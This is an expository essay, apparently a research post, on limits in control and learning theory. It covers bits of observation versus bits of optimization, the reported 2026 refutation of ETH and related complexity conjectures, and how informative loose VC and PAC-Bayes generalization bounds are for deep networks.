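John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible, where "optimization" means steering the world into a small set of outcomes. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) proves that the answer is "arbitrarily many", contrary to the natural conjecture of one bit for one bit. The proof is an example in which an action's effect depends on whether the action's first bits match the observation.

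In one example, a lock lets a controller set a million random bits to zero only if it enters the correct one-bit password. A blind guess succeeds half the time and removes 500,000 bits of entropy. A controller that sees the password removes all million, so observing one bit lets it remove 500,000 more. With a 50-bit password, a blind guess removes about a billionth of a bit, so observing the 50 bits lets the controller remove nearly a million more.

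This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because of how ΔH_open is defined. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, their longer paper, defines it as a maximum over every probability distribution the system might have, not only the actual one. Under a distribution that puts all the probability on a single password, blind action removes the full million bits, so ΔH_open is a million. The theorem therefore allows the closed-loop controller to remove up to 1,000,001 bits with a one-bit password, which is valid but useless as a limit on the value of observation.

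A simple multiplier cannot replace the one-for-one rule either. A blind agent can guess an n-bit password correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so in the lock example observation multiplies the result by 2ⁿ. But for Touchette and Lloyd's switch, observation raises the reduction from zero to one bit, which no multiplier can do. An agent's large effects are therefore weak evidence of detailed knowledge unless the researcher also knows which locks and switches its environment contains.

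### Limits that rest on conjectures

The limits of Shannon and of Touchette and Lloyd are unconditional, meaning that their proofs don't rely on unproved conjectures. Most strong limits on computing time are conditional. Researchers assume that one well-studied problem is hard, then prove that a fast algorithm for another problem would contradict that assumption.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was one of the most widely used assumptions. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. A stronger version, SETH, allows longer conditions. As Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) state it, for every ε > 0 there is a condition length for which no algorithm takes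 only about 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Lance Fortnow covered the result that week in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on *Computational Complexity*, his blog with Gasarch (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). Aaronson (2026) gave the new running time for 3-SAT as roughly exp(n/√log n). Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false too. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

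Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers had relied on ETH. One piece of guidance that lost its support was the advice not to look for a much faster way to compute edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The standard method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no algorithm could compute edit distance in n^(2−δ) steps, for any fixed δ > 0, unless SETH was false. Bringmann's *Fine-Grained Complexity* surveys many similar results, including limits on how fast algorithms can find the longest common subsequence of two strings or compare the shapes of curves.

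Some readers had already overlooked the condition. The Boston Globe's headline on the edit-distance result was "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist". In a reply on Geomblog's *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016), Indyk agreed that the headline left much to be desired and noted that the paper's title included "unless SETH is false".

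Backurs and Indyk's theorem is still correct, but its condition no longer holds. This does not give a faster algorithm for edit distance, because the proof shows how to turn a fast algorithm for edit distance into a fast one for SAT, not the reverse. The quadratic limit may still be true, but researchers have lost this reason to believe it and therefore have more reason to look for a faster algorithm.

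Two other standard assumptions failed the same month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could improve on the exponents in the textbook running times, n² and n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Some problems are equivalent to APSP, so they also have faster algorithms, and the old guidance about their exponents is now false as well as unsupported. Little has changed in practice yet. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps, even with no extra overhead.

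Complexity theorists had tried to guard against a failure of this kind. A 2016 student paper on MIT OpenCourseWare describes the popular conjecture that at least one of SETH, the 3SUM conjecture and the APSP conjecture was true. Researchers in three separate fields had failed to find faster algorithms, which made the conjecture seem safe, but their failures had a common cause, the limits of what people had managed to discover. AI models overcame all three within weeks. Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier that many people's failure to solve 3SUM was "not mathematical evidence", in a note that appears in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

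A false limit can also last longer than a false upper bound, because a researcher who trusts the limit doesn't run the search that would expose it, while an engineer who trusts the bound may see the method fail. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic of ETH, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

The same risk applies to Kosoy's Plan A, because the cryptographic standard of evidence allows unproved hardness assumptions. However, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* explains that the refutation of ETH does not directly break existing encryption.

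No new algorithm can beat Shannon's limit, because the limit depends on how much information reaches the receiver and already allows the receiver unlimited computing power. It also depends on the model of the channel, so a stronger transmitter or a different pattern of noise changes the capacity. Shannon's proof ignored computing time, so it left open whether a practical decoder could work near capacity, and engineers took 45 years to find one.

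## What VC theory contributed although its numbers were too large

Learning theory also has limits that no algorithm can beat, however powerful the computer. These limits and a nearly matching upper bound both depend on the VC dimension, which Kosoy cited as the precedent for Plan C. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the theory in Moscow in the 1960s with design in mind. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) notes that in their first paper on it, they called a result of this kind "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms".

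### From counting classifiers to counting labelings

The bound for a finite class contains the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so it gives no limit for an infinite class. Even a simple fever test belongs to an infinite class, because the cut-off temperature can be any number. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, solved this by counting labelings instead of classifiers. Two cut-offs that give every patient in the sample the same label also make the same mistakes on it, so the proof can treat them as one. Cut-offs can label 10,000 patients in at most 10,001 ways, out of 2^10,000 possible labelings.

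The growth function m(n) is the largest number of labelings that a class can produce on n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either the class can produce all 2ⁿ labelings for every n, or m(n) grows no faster than some power of n. The VC dimension, written h, is the largest n for which m(n) is 2ⁿ. For straight lines in the plane, h is 3, because a line can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never separate four in all sixteen. A sharper version, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, shows that m(n) is at most (en/h)^h when n exceeds h. Lines can therefore label 100 points in at most about 744,000 ways, out of roughly 10³⁰.

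A classifier's true error also depends on cases outside the sample, so the proof imagines a second sample of n cases. If some classifier's training error is more than ε away from its true error, then with probability at least one half its error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. Only 2n cases now matter, and the class can label them in at most m(2n) ways. For any one labeling, a random division of the cases into two halves produces a difference that large with probability at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). Adding up over the labelings, and doubling to allow for the "one half", gives

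P(some classifier's gap exceeds ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) e^(−ε²n/8)

When h is finite, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than m(2n) grows, so the probability tends to zero. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a limit on the gap of order √(h ln(n/h)/n). Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, uses a version with better constants:

true error ≤ training error + √[ (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]

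With δ at 0.05, this formula gives the following values.

| VC dimension | Limit on the gap with 10,000 examples | Examples needed to bring the limit to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (lines in the plane) | 0.058 | about 14,000 |
| 100 | 0.25 | about 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | about 4 million |
| 3,700 | 1.00 | about 15 million |

### What a finite VC dimension guarantees

Although these numbers are large, the theory's main result is exact. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a learner can guarantee results close to those of the best classifier in the class, for every possible source of data, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension.

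The dimension must be finite, or no number of examples can guarantee a low error. Suppose the class can label h points in every way, and the data source picks among them at random after a coin toss has fixed each point's label. After h/2 examples, the learner has seen at most half the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so its expected error is at least 1/4 whatever its method. If the dimension is infinite, h can be arbitrarily large, so a source like this exists for any number of examples.

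More detailed lower bounds show how the error must depend on h and n. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best achievable worst-case error is of order h/n if some member of the class labels every case correctly. With noisy labels, a learner needs on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of the best classifier, according to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026). This corresponds to an excess error of order √(h/n), so in the worst case the VC bound is too high only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. A designer who wants a much better guarantee has to assume something about the data.

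The theory also showed that, contrary to intuition, the number of parameters in a class does not determine its capacity. Burges describes a class with a single parameter α, which labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx). On the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, a suitable α can encode any list of labels in its digits, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

An infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee that holds for every data source, but a classifier may still do well on a particular source. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. It fits any training set perfectly and has infinite VC dimension, yet it can perform well.

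### Why the bound exceeded 1 for a working network

Léon Bottou's *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate* lists five possible reasons why VC bounds are so loose. Three also apply to the finite-class bound: it allows for the worst possible data, it covers classifiers that no reasonable training method would produce, and it adds up probabilities without accounting for overlaps. The other two are specific to VC theory. The step that introduces a second sample is conservative, and the VC dimension gives only an upper limit on the number of labelings.

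To study these effects, Bottou took 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and randomly split them into 500 for training and 500 for testing. He did this 1,000 times, each time training LeNet5, an image-recognition network with 60,000 adjustable parameters, from the same initial weights. The median training error was 0.075 and the median test error was 0.14. He could skip the second-sample step because he directly bounded the difference in error between the two halves.

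Bottou recorded which of the 1,000 images each trained network misclassified. The bound depends on how many different error patterns can occur. The network's VC dimension is larger than 1,000, so VC theory allows all 2^1000 patterns, and the limit on the median test error is 1.25. The same formula would match the observed error if only 62 patterns could occur, and would still give a limit of about 0.22 with 100 million.

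He could not count the patterns that training produces. After 18,000 splits he had 18,000 different patterns, which implied with over 80% confidence that there were more than 100 million. But two patterns typically differed on only about 75 images, compared with about 180 if each network's errors had fallen on random images. The bad events therefore overlapped heavily, and adding up their probabilities gave a much larger bound than necessary.

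Bottou then grouped similar patterns and added up probabilities over the groups, allowing for the differences within each group. For 10,000 splits, he needed only one group if its members could differ from a central pattern on up to 120 images, but 3,317 groups if the limit was 50. The resulting bounds were within a factor of two of the observed test error.

Most of the looseness disappeared once Bottou took the actual data and training method into account. This took thousands of training runs, and he conceded that measuring the test error would take a fraction of the time. He valued the work as an explanation. Many images were always classified correctly, or always incorrectly, regardless of which half of the data they were in, so only the remaining images accounted for the differences between the networks.

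### Tasks that learned at the worst-case rate

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro tested how fast the bound falls instead of its value. When a network can fit the task perfectly, the bound on its error falls roughly as h/n. They trained small networks on four artificial tasks and measured how the average error on 2,048 new cases fell as the training set grew.

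In the "majority" task, the network had to decide whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1. In the "threshold" task, it had to decide whether 50 numbers between 0 and 1 added up to more than 25. The other two tasks were harder versions with 26 inputs, in which an extra binary input could reverse the correct answer.

In both threshold tasks, the error fell approximately as 1/n. The 1/n curves had squared correlations of 0.996 and 0.997 with the transformed data, compared with 0.943 and 0.959 for exponential curves. One theoretical bound was within a small constant factor of the measured errors, though Cohn and Tesauro warned that it might not strictly apply to their training method. In the majority task, the error fell exponentially. An exponential curve also fitted the harder majority task better than a 1/n curve, but a further check of the fit was inconclusive.

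The VC dimension is the same for the binary and the real-valued versions, so it could not have predicted this difference. But the worst-case rate described learning fairly well on two tasks that nobody had designed to be difficult. Some statistical theories predicted exponential learning when there is a gap between perfect classifiers and the next best, but Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of such a gap in the tasks where learning was exponential.

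The VC bound allows a different worst-case data source for each sample size, while a practitioner usually collects more data from the same source. Bousquet and colleagues later explained how this can make the worst-case rate differ from the rate on every individual source. They proved that for a fixed source without label noise, the best guaranteed rate for any class of at least three hypotheses is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

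With a finite class of classifiers, error eventually falls exponentially as examples are added. If ε is the smallest nonzero error in the class, any given imperfect classifier fits n examples by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A network with 50 binary inputs can compute only finitely many functions, so this result applies to the majority task. But a classifier could be wrong on just one of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, so the argument guarantees rapid improvement only after about 10¹⁵ examples, whereas Cohn and Tesauro observed it with at most 500.

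### From capacity control to support vector machines

The VC bound suggests a method for choosing a model, which Vapnik called structural risk minimization. Before seeing the data, a designer arranges classifiers in nested classes of increasing VC dimension. The designer then finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each class. A class can be too small to capture real patterns or so large that its classifiers also fit noise, so the designer picks the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and VC term. Comparing many classes loosens the bound only slightly. For 100 classes, the designer replaces δ with δ/100, which adds 4.6 to the numerator under the square root.

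Support vector machines came out of this line of work. When a flat boundary can separate two groups of points, the machine finds the boundary with the widest margin, the empty strip between the groups. To draw curved boundaries, it uses a kernel, a function that in effect places the data in a space with many more dimensions. By Burges's formula, the VC dimension is then about 183 million for 16 × 16 images with one degree-four kernel, and it can be infinite with the popular Gaussian kernel. Yet support vector machines matched or beat competing methods in most of the applications Burges surveyed.

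Wide margins offered a possible explanation. Suppose all the data lie in a ball of diameter D and every boundary must have a margin of at least M. Burges shows that the VC dimension of a related family of classifiers is then at most D²/M², rounded up, plus 1, however many dimensions the space has. If the ball is ten times as wide as the margin, the VC dimension is at most 101, even in a space of 183 million dimensions.

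But this theorem doesn't cover support vector machines. The related family counts every new point that falls inside the margin or outside the ball as correct, which no real classifier can do. Vapnik's original argument for support vector machines was also flawed, because it let the data determine the nested classes. Other researchers repaired the argument, but their bounds were much looser still. Burges concluded that no existing theory guaranteed good results for these machines.

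He also tested whether the formula could help a designer choose a setting. Using 10,000 training images and 60,000 test images of handwritten digits, he varied the width of a Gaussian kernel and computed the VC bound with D²/M² in place of the true VC dimension. In the case he plotted, the bound was about 100 times the test error, but both were lowest at the same width. In experiments on the digits 2 to 9, the squared width that minimized the bound was always smaller than the best one, but within a factor of two of it. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive.

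Burges compared the VC bound with another bound, under which the expected error is at most the expected fraction of training examples that help determine the boundary. This second bound was tighter, but it had no minimum in the range he tested, so it could not help choose the setting. The comparison is some evidence for using loose bounds to select models, a use for which Bousquet saw "little hope". But it comes from one kind of data and one adjustable setting, and the VC formula was not a valid bound for the machines it was used to rank.

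Bousquet objected that a common argument for maximizing the margin would justify almost any preference. The argument is that a large margin means a low VC dimension. Suppose a designer prefers classifiers whose weights are close to the digits of the designer's phone number. The set of classifiers within a distance x of that number grows with x, so its VC dimension never falls as x increases. By the same reasoning, the designer should minimize the distance to the phone number.

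Bousquet thinks the margin is justified because large margins go with low error. VC theory supports trading some fit for a smaller class, but the designer has to find out which small classes contain good classifiers. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the compatible point that a small class containing only complicated classifiers gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

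### Networks that fit random labels

By the 2010s, successful networks had far more parameters than training examples, so bounds based on parameter counts were vacuous. Defenders of the classical explanation could still argue that training reaches only a small part of the function class. Bottou had mentioned the idea that networks perform well because poor optimization methods can't move them far from their initial weights.

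Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this reply by training standard networks on images with random labels. One was a small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, trained on CIFAR10, a collection of images in ten categories. They also switched off regularization, the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting.

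| Training labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Random cropping and a penalty on large weights | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorized the random labels with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

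These results rule out explanations based on bounds on the generalization gap that hold for every data source and depend only on the network, the training method and the number of examples. Any such bound must be at least about 0.90, because the gap was that large with random labels. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 0.11 to 0.14, and better constants or a cleverer proof can't bring it below 0.90. This argument doesn't apply to bounds that also use the actual data, as Bottou's did.

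Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a related problem with the bound's rate. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier errs on 10% of new cases. A network that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on new cases is at least 10%, and no bound on that gap can shrink to zero as n grows.

Experiments also weakened the classical design advice, which was to look for a class of intermediate size and to regularize large ones. Zhang and colleagues' network still reached 85.75% test accuracy without the regularization they tested. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a further departure from the theory, called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data can rise as the classical theory predicts, then fall again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

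This makes the VC dimension a weaker precedent for Kosoy's Plan C. A designer who accepted only networks with a useful VC guarantee would have rejected the ones that worked best. The designer would at least have erred toward caution, because bad networks had no such guarantee either.

Theorists in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they describe the status of VC theory. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* calls the random-label result a sign of the theory's "breakdown" for very large models. Zhao stresses that the theory still describes exactly when learning is possible for every data source, but that its guarantees are often too coarse for deep learning. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that an experiment cannot contradict a theorem whose conditions it does not meet. In their account, the classical advice is still correct for anyone who wants the classical guarantee, but is now less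 useful for choosing models and explaining their success.

This last description fits the evidence best. VC theory never implied that a network without a guarantee would fail, though many practitioners drew that conclusion. Sterkenburg and colleagues also quote a textbook in which Goodfellow and colleagues write that designers rarely use the bounds directly, but that the bounds provide an "intellectual justification" for machine learning.

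Many newer explanations start from the fact that training must choose among all the networks that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, the standard training method chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers often call such a solution "simple" and therefore expect it to work well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the size of a class of models, and that they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model. Which of two models counts as simpler also depends on the language used to describe them.

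## Telling an informative loose bound from a misleading one

Designers got useful guidance from the VC bound even where its value was far above 1. This doesn't mean that every loose bound deserves the same trust, because anyone can write a valid bound that favours whatever they happen to like. A reader of *The State of Tight Bounds* raised this objection with a one-line example. Suppose a model has an adjustable parameter θ, and consider the bound

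error ≤ 1 + θ²

The bound is never below 1, and no error rate exceeds 1, so it is valid for every model and data source. It is smallest at θ = 0, so a designer who minimizes it will set θ to 0 whatever the problem. The reader wanted a "sniff test" that would reject this formula but keep the useful loose bounds.

### Slack and shape

Langford first replied that several of the bounds he had listed, unlike this one, never exceed 1. That excludes the example, since capping 1 + θ² at 1 gives the same value for every θ. But capping the VC bound for a large network also gives a constant, so this rule would reject bounds the reader wanted to keep.

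A bound can also stay below 1 and still favour an arbitrary choice. A second reader, Balaji, pointed out that PAC-Bayes bounds start from a "prior", the weights that the designer gives to the candidate models before seeing the data. Each prior produces a different valid bound. In the simplest case, ln(1/P(h)) replaces the term ln|H| in the finite-class bound, where P(h) is the weight of classifier h and the weights sum to 1. With 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the limit on the generalization gap is 0.02 for a classifier with weight 2^−10 and 0.19 for one with weight 2^−1000. If a designer gave the large weights to classifiers that resemble a phone number, as in Bousquet's example, the bound would still be valid but would be tighter for those classifiers.

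Langford agreed that an arbitrary prior is absurd, but thought a good one could lead to a sensible algorithm. He hoped theory would show how much training error to accept in exchange for lower complexity. He did not expect it to show which kind of complexity to reduce, because that depends on the problem.

His main defence was tightness. If a bound is within 0.01 of the true error for every classifier, the classifier with the lowest bound has an error within 0.01 of the best classifier's. Minimizing a loose bound such as 1 + θ² can produce a classifier with any error rate.

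Balaji answered that the size of the slack matters less than whether it is the same for every model. Suppose two models have true errors of 0.10 and 0.15. Bounds of 5.10 and 5.15 are far too high as estimates but rank the models correctly, while bounds of 0.30 and 0.20 are much tighter but reverse the ranking. Balaji also said that Matthias Seeger, who had developed bounds of this kind, reported that some of them did not rise and fall with the true error as a setting such as the strength of regularization varied.

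Langford agreed that a bound at a constant distance from the truth would be great to minimize, but he had no idea how to obtain one. He also conceded that nobody fully understood which bounds are sensible to minimize.

Their exchange suggests three tests of a loose bound's form. Theorists can look for a lower bound with the same dependence on a quantity, which would show that the error depends on that quantity. Experimenters can check whether the error changes in the direction the bound predicts. They can also vary something that doesn't affect the error and check whether the bound stays the same.

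### Where a dependency comes from

The VC bound does well on the first test. No learner can avoid an excess error of order √(h/n) in the worst case, so the dependence on h and n comes from the learning problem itself. No such theorem holds for 1 + θ², because a model with θ = 100 may be perfect.

If an error bound has no matching lower bound, its dependence on a quantity may come only from the proof. For example, theorists later revised the dependence on task length in a well-known bound for imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert.

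A dependency can also be real for one training method and meaningless outside it. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with support vector machines. A linear classifier's weight vector w determines the boundary between the two labels. Doubling w doesn't move the boundary, so the error stays the same, but one standard bound grows with the length of w.

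The length of w is informative when w comes directly from training, because training picks the shortest w that still gives every example a score of at least 1. A short w therefore means a wide margin. Doubling the weights after training raises the bound without raising the error, while halving them pushes some scores below 1, so the theorem no longer applies. A designer can use this bound to compare trained machines, but not as a reason to shrink the weights by hand.

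### Ranking thousands of networks

By 2019, theorists had proposed dozens of quantities to replace the VC dimension for neural networks. Most gave vacuous bounds, so researchers began to test how well the quantities ranked networks. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a contest to find better measures, accepts that a vacuous measure can be informative if it compares models correctly.

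Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of generalization measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven training choices, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, with three options for each, and trained the resulting 3⁷ (2,187) networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same low training loss. Repeats and a second set of images brought the total above 10,000.

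For each of more than 40 measures, they computed Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A perfect measure scores 1, a random one about 0 and a perfectly reversed one −1.

| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, only depth varies | τ, only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.909 | 0 |
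| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.546 | −0.076 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

The spectral bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. It ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Under both this bound and the VC dimension, deeper networks should have had larger generalization gaps, but they had smaller ones. The VC dimension fails as a guide to depth even though it has a matching lower bound, because that lower bound concerns the worst data source and these networks were trained on photographs.

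The path norm combines the squared weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness measures the smallest change to the weights that raises the training error to 10%. The worst-case bound should always be larger than the PAC-Bayes bound, because it uses the most harmful changes rather than random ones. The looser worst-case bound still ranked the networks better overall, which supports Balaji's view that a bound's shape matters more than its slack.

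A high τ can be misleading too. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and at random when depths were equal, would score 0.362, almost as high as the path norm. They therefore also averaged τ over comparisons in which only one choice varied. On this score, the depth-only measure fell to 0.11 and the path norm only to 0.311.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to averaging because an average can hide a complete failure, and they held that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part. They compared networks that differed in a single choice and ignored differences in the generalization gap too small to separate from noise. Across 1.6 million ranking evaluations, each of their 24 measures had at least one comparison in which its prediction was wrong every time.

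Most measures correctly followed changes in the number of training examples. All the measures had trouble predicting the effect of width, but width hardly affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. One PAC-Bayes measure's failures on depth came almost entirely from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

The worst-case standard is right for a theory meant to explain why networks generalize. A designer who only has to choose a depth needs only a measure that ranks depths correctly and has been tested on similar networks and data. Even this weaker standard excludes many published bounds. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that many bounds have the wrong dependencies, so they can't be defended, as theorists often defend vacuous bounds, by saying that their constants are not optimal or that their purpose is qualitative.

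### Bounds that grow with more data

The most basic trend in learning is that more data leads to fewer errors. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several bounds for deep networks could increase as the training set grows.

A bound with a form like √(c/n), where n is the amount of training data, can grow as n increases, even though n is in the denominator. This is because c depends on the trained network's weights, and training on more data can produce larger weights. If four times as much data makes c sixteen times as large, the bound doubles. Dziugaite and colleagues saw this effect in some of their measures, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

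*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers one possible cause, that the network's margins are distorted only near the training examples, but experiments gave this hypothesis no strong support. The paper then examines uniform convergence, the proof technique behind the finite-class and VC bounds, which limits the gap for every classifier in a set at once.

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which two-sided uniform convergence must fail, even when it is applied only to the classifiers that training actually produces. These classifiers all have test errors below some small ε, but the technique can't guarantee an error below 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, every classifier is right at least 99% of the time, but the technique can't show that the error is below 99%.

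A two-sided bound can be loose because it also has to cover classifiers that do much worse on the training sample than elsewhere. For a typical training set, the classifiers it covers include one that is wrong on nearly all the training examples and right almost everywhere else. A proof that covers both this classifier and the trained one must allow for the larger of their gaps between error on the sample and error elsewhere. Better constants would not help, because the looseness comes from the method of proof.

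### Changes that leave the error alone

The path norm did well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, so it was a natural choice for a harder test. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. They changed only the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) or its learning rate (which sets the size of each update).

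| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Falls steadily from about 100,000 |
| Adam, 0.01 | Stays far lower, near 0.1, and changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 and falls about ten-thousandfold |

These changes barely affected the test error. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis corrupted more and more of the training labels to make the task harder. With SGD, the path norm fell as corruption increased at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose at 0.1. A researcher who saw results for only one learning rate could conclude that the path norm falls with difficulty or that it rises, depending on the rate.

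Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because different optimizers can lead to different classifiers. They agree that it should respond when the predictions change, and object only to large swings when predictions and test error stay essentially the same. Their clearest evidence comes from networks whose output doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same factor. For these networks, they proved that a suitable schedule of rising learning rates produces exactly the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. If the weights grow by 0.01% per step, for instance, they are 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. In experiments on handwritten digits, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed almost flat.

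They also measured the typical factor by which each quantity differs between two networks whose test errors are within one percentage point of each other. This factor was 1.7 for the standard PAC-Bayes measure, 2.9 for the path norm and about 10²⁸ for the main term of the spectral bound. The number of parameters didn't vary at all, so it had a perfect stability score even though it ranks networks badly, which shows that stability is necessary but not enough. The standard PAC-Bayes measure was unstable by this score, though less sensitive to training changes than many others. Another weakness was that, with the training settings fixed, its values were nearly the same on three image collections of very different difficulty.

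One bound followed the difficulty of the data much better. Louis had developed it with Guillermo Valle-Pérez, and it doesn't use the trained weights. It depends on P, the probability that a network with random weights would label all n training examples correctly. For tasks with two labels,

−ln(1 − error) < [ ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

Here δ allows for an unlucky training set and γ for an unlucky choice among the functions that fit it. Suppose n is 10,000 and δ and γ are both 0.05. If P is 2^−1000, the error is below 0.07. If the labels come from coin tosses, P is 2^−10,000 on average, and the bound is 0.50, which is the true error rate for such labels. The bound can therefore differ between real and random labels, unlike any bound that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples.

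The bound is stable partly because its formula leaves out the optimizer, so it can't help anyone choose one. It also covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, rather than the network that someone trained. Zhang and Louis estimated P by treating the network as infinitely wide.

### Tight bounds that explain little

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues published bounds that they considered tight enough to explain generalization. To compute a bound, they compressed a trained network into a coarser one that takes few bits to describe, then added a complexity term to the compressed network's training error.

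Zhang and Louis examined the bound's two parts, training error and complexity, separately. Deep networks often have almost no training error, but the compressed ones had a lot, and it grew with the size of the training set until it was close to their test error. Most of the bound therefore came from mistakes the compressed networks made on the training data, which were measured directly. The complexity, before division by the number of examples, stayed almost flat as the data increased.

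If the complexity stays flat as n grows, dividing it by n still gives a shrinking limit on the gap, so flatness alone is not a defect. But a designer would learn more from this bound about the quality of the compression than about why the original network works.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report useful bounds without compression for 30 networks trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, including a bound of 0.3 for a network with a validation error of 0.2. Their method divides the input space into regions. One version of the bound uses the network's average loss in each region, which nobody can compute exactly, and they offer this version as an aid to understanding. To get numbers, they replace these average losses with the largest possible loss, and they recommend the resulting bound only for certification.

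The certification version can't be valid as stated, however close its values are to the errors of good networks. The amount it adds to the training error depends on how many training images fall in each region, but not on the network. Suppose a program memorizes the training labels and answers wrongly on every other image. Its training error is 0, so the formula would limit its true error to 0.3, when the true error is close to 1. The theorem allows the model to depend on the training data, so it should cover this program.

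### A loose bound with separate terms

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of why the generalization gap of language models doesn't grow with model size. Its bound is loose, but researchers can measure each of its terms separately.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that occur, measured in nats. Finzi and colleagues studied models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. They rounded each parameter to a few bits, which limited the number of possible models. They also mixed a little random guessing into the predictions, because otherwise a single confident mistake could have an unlimited loss.

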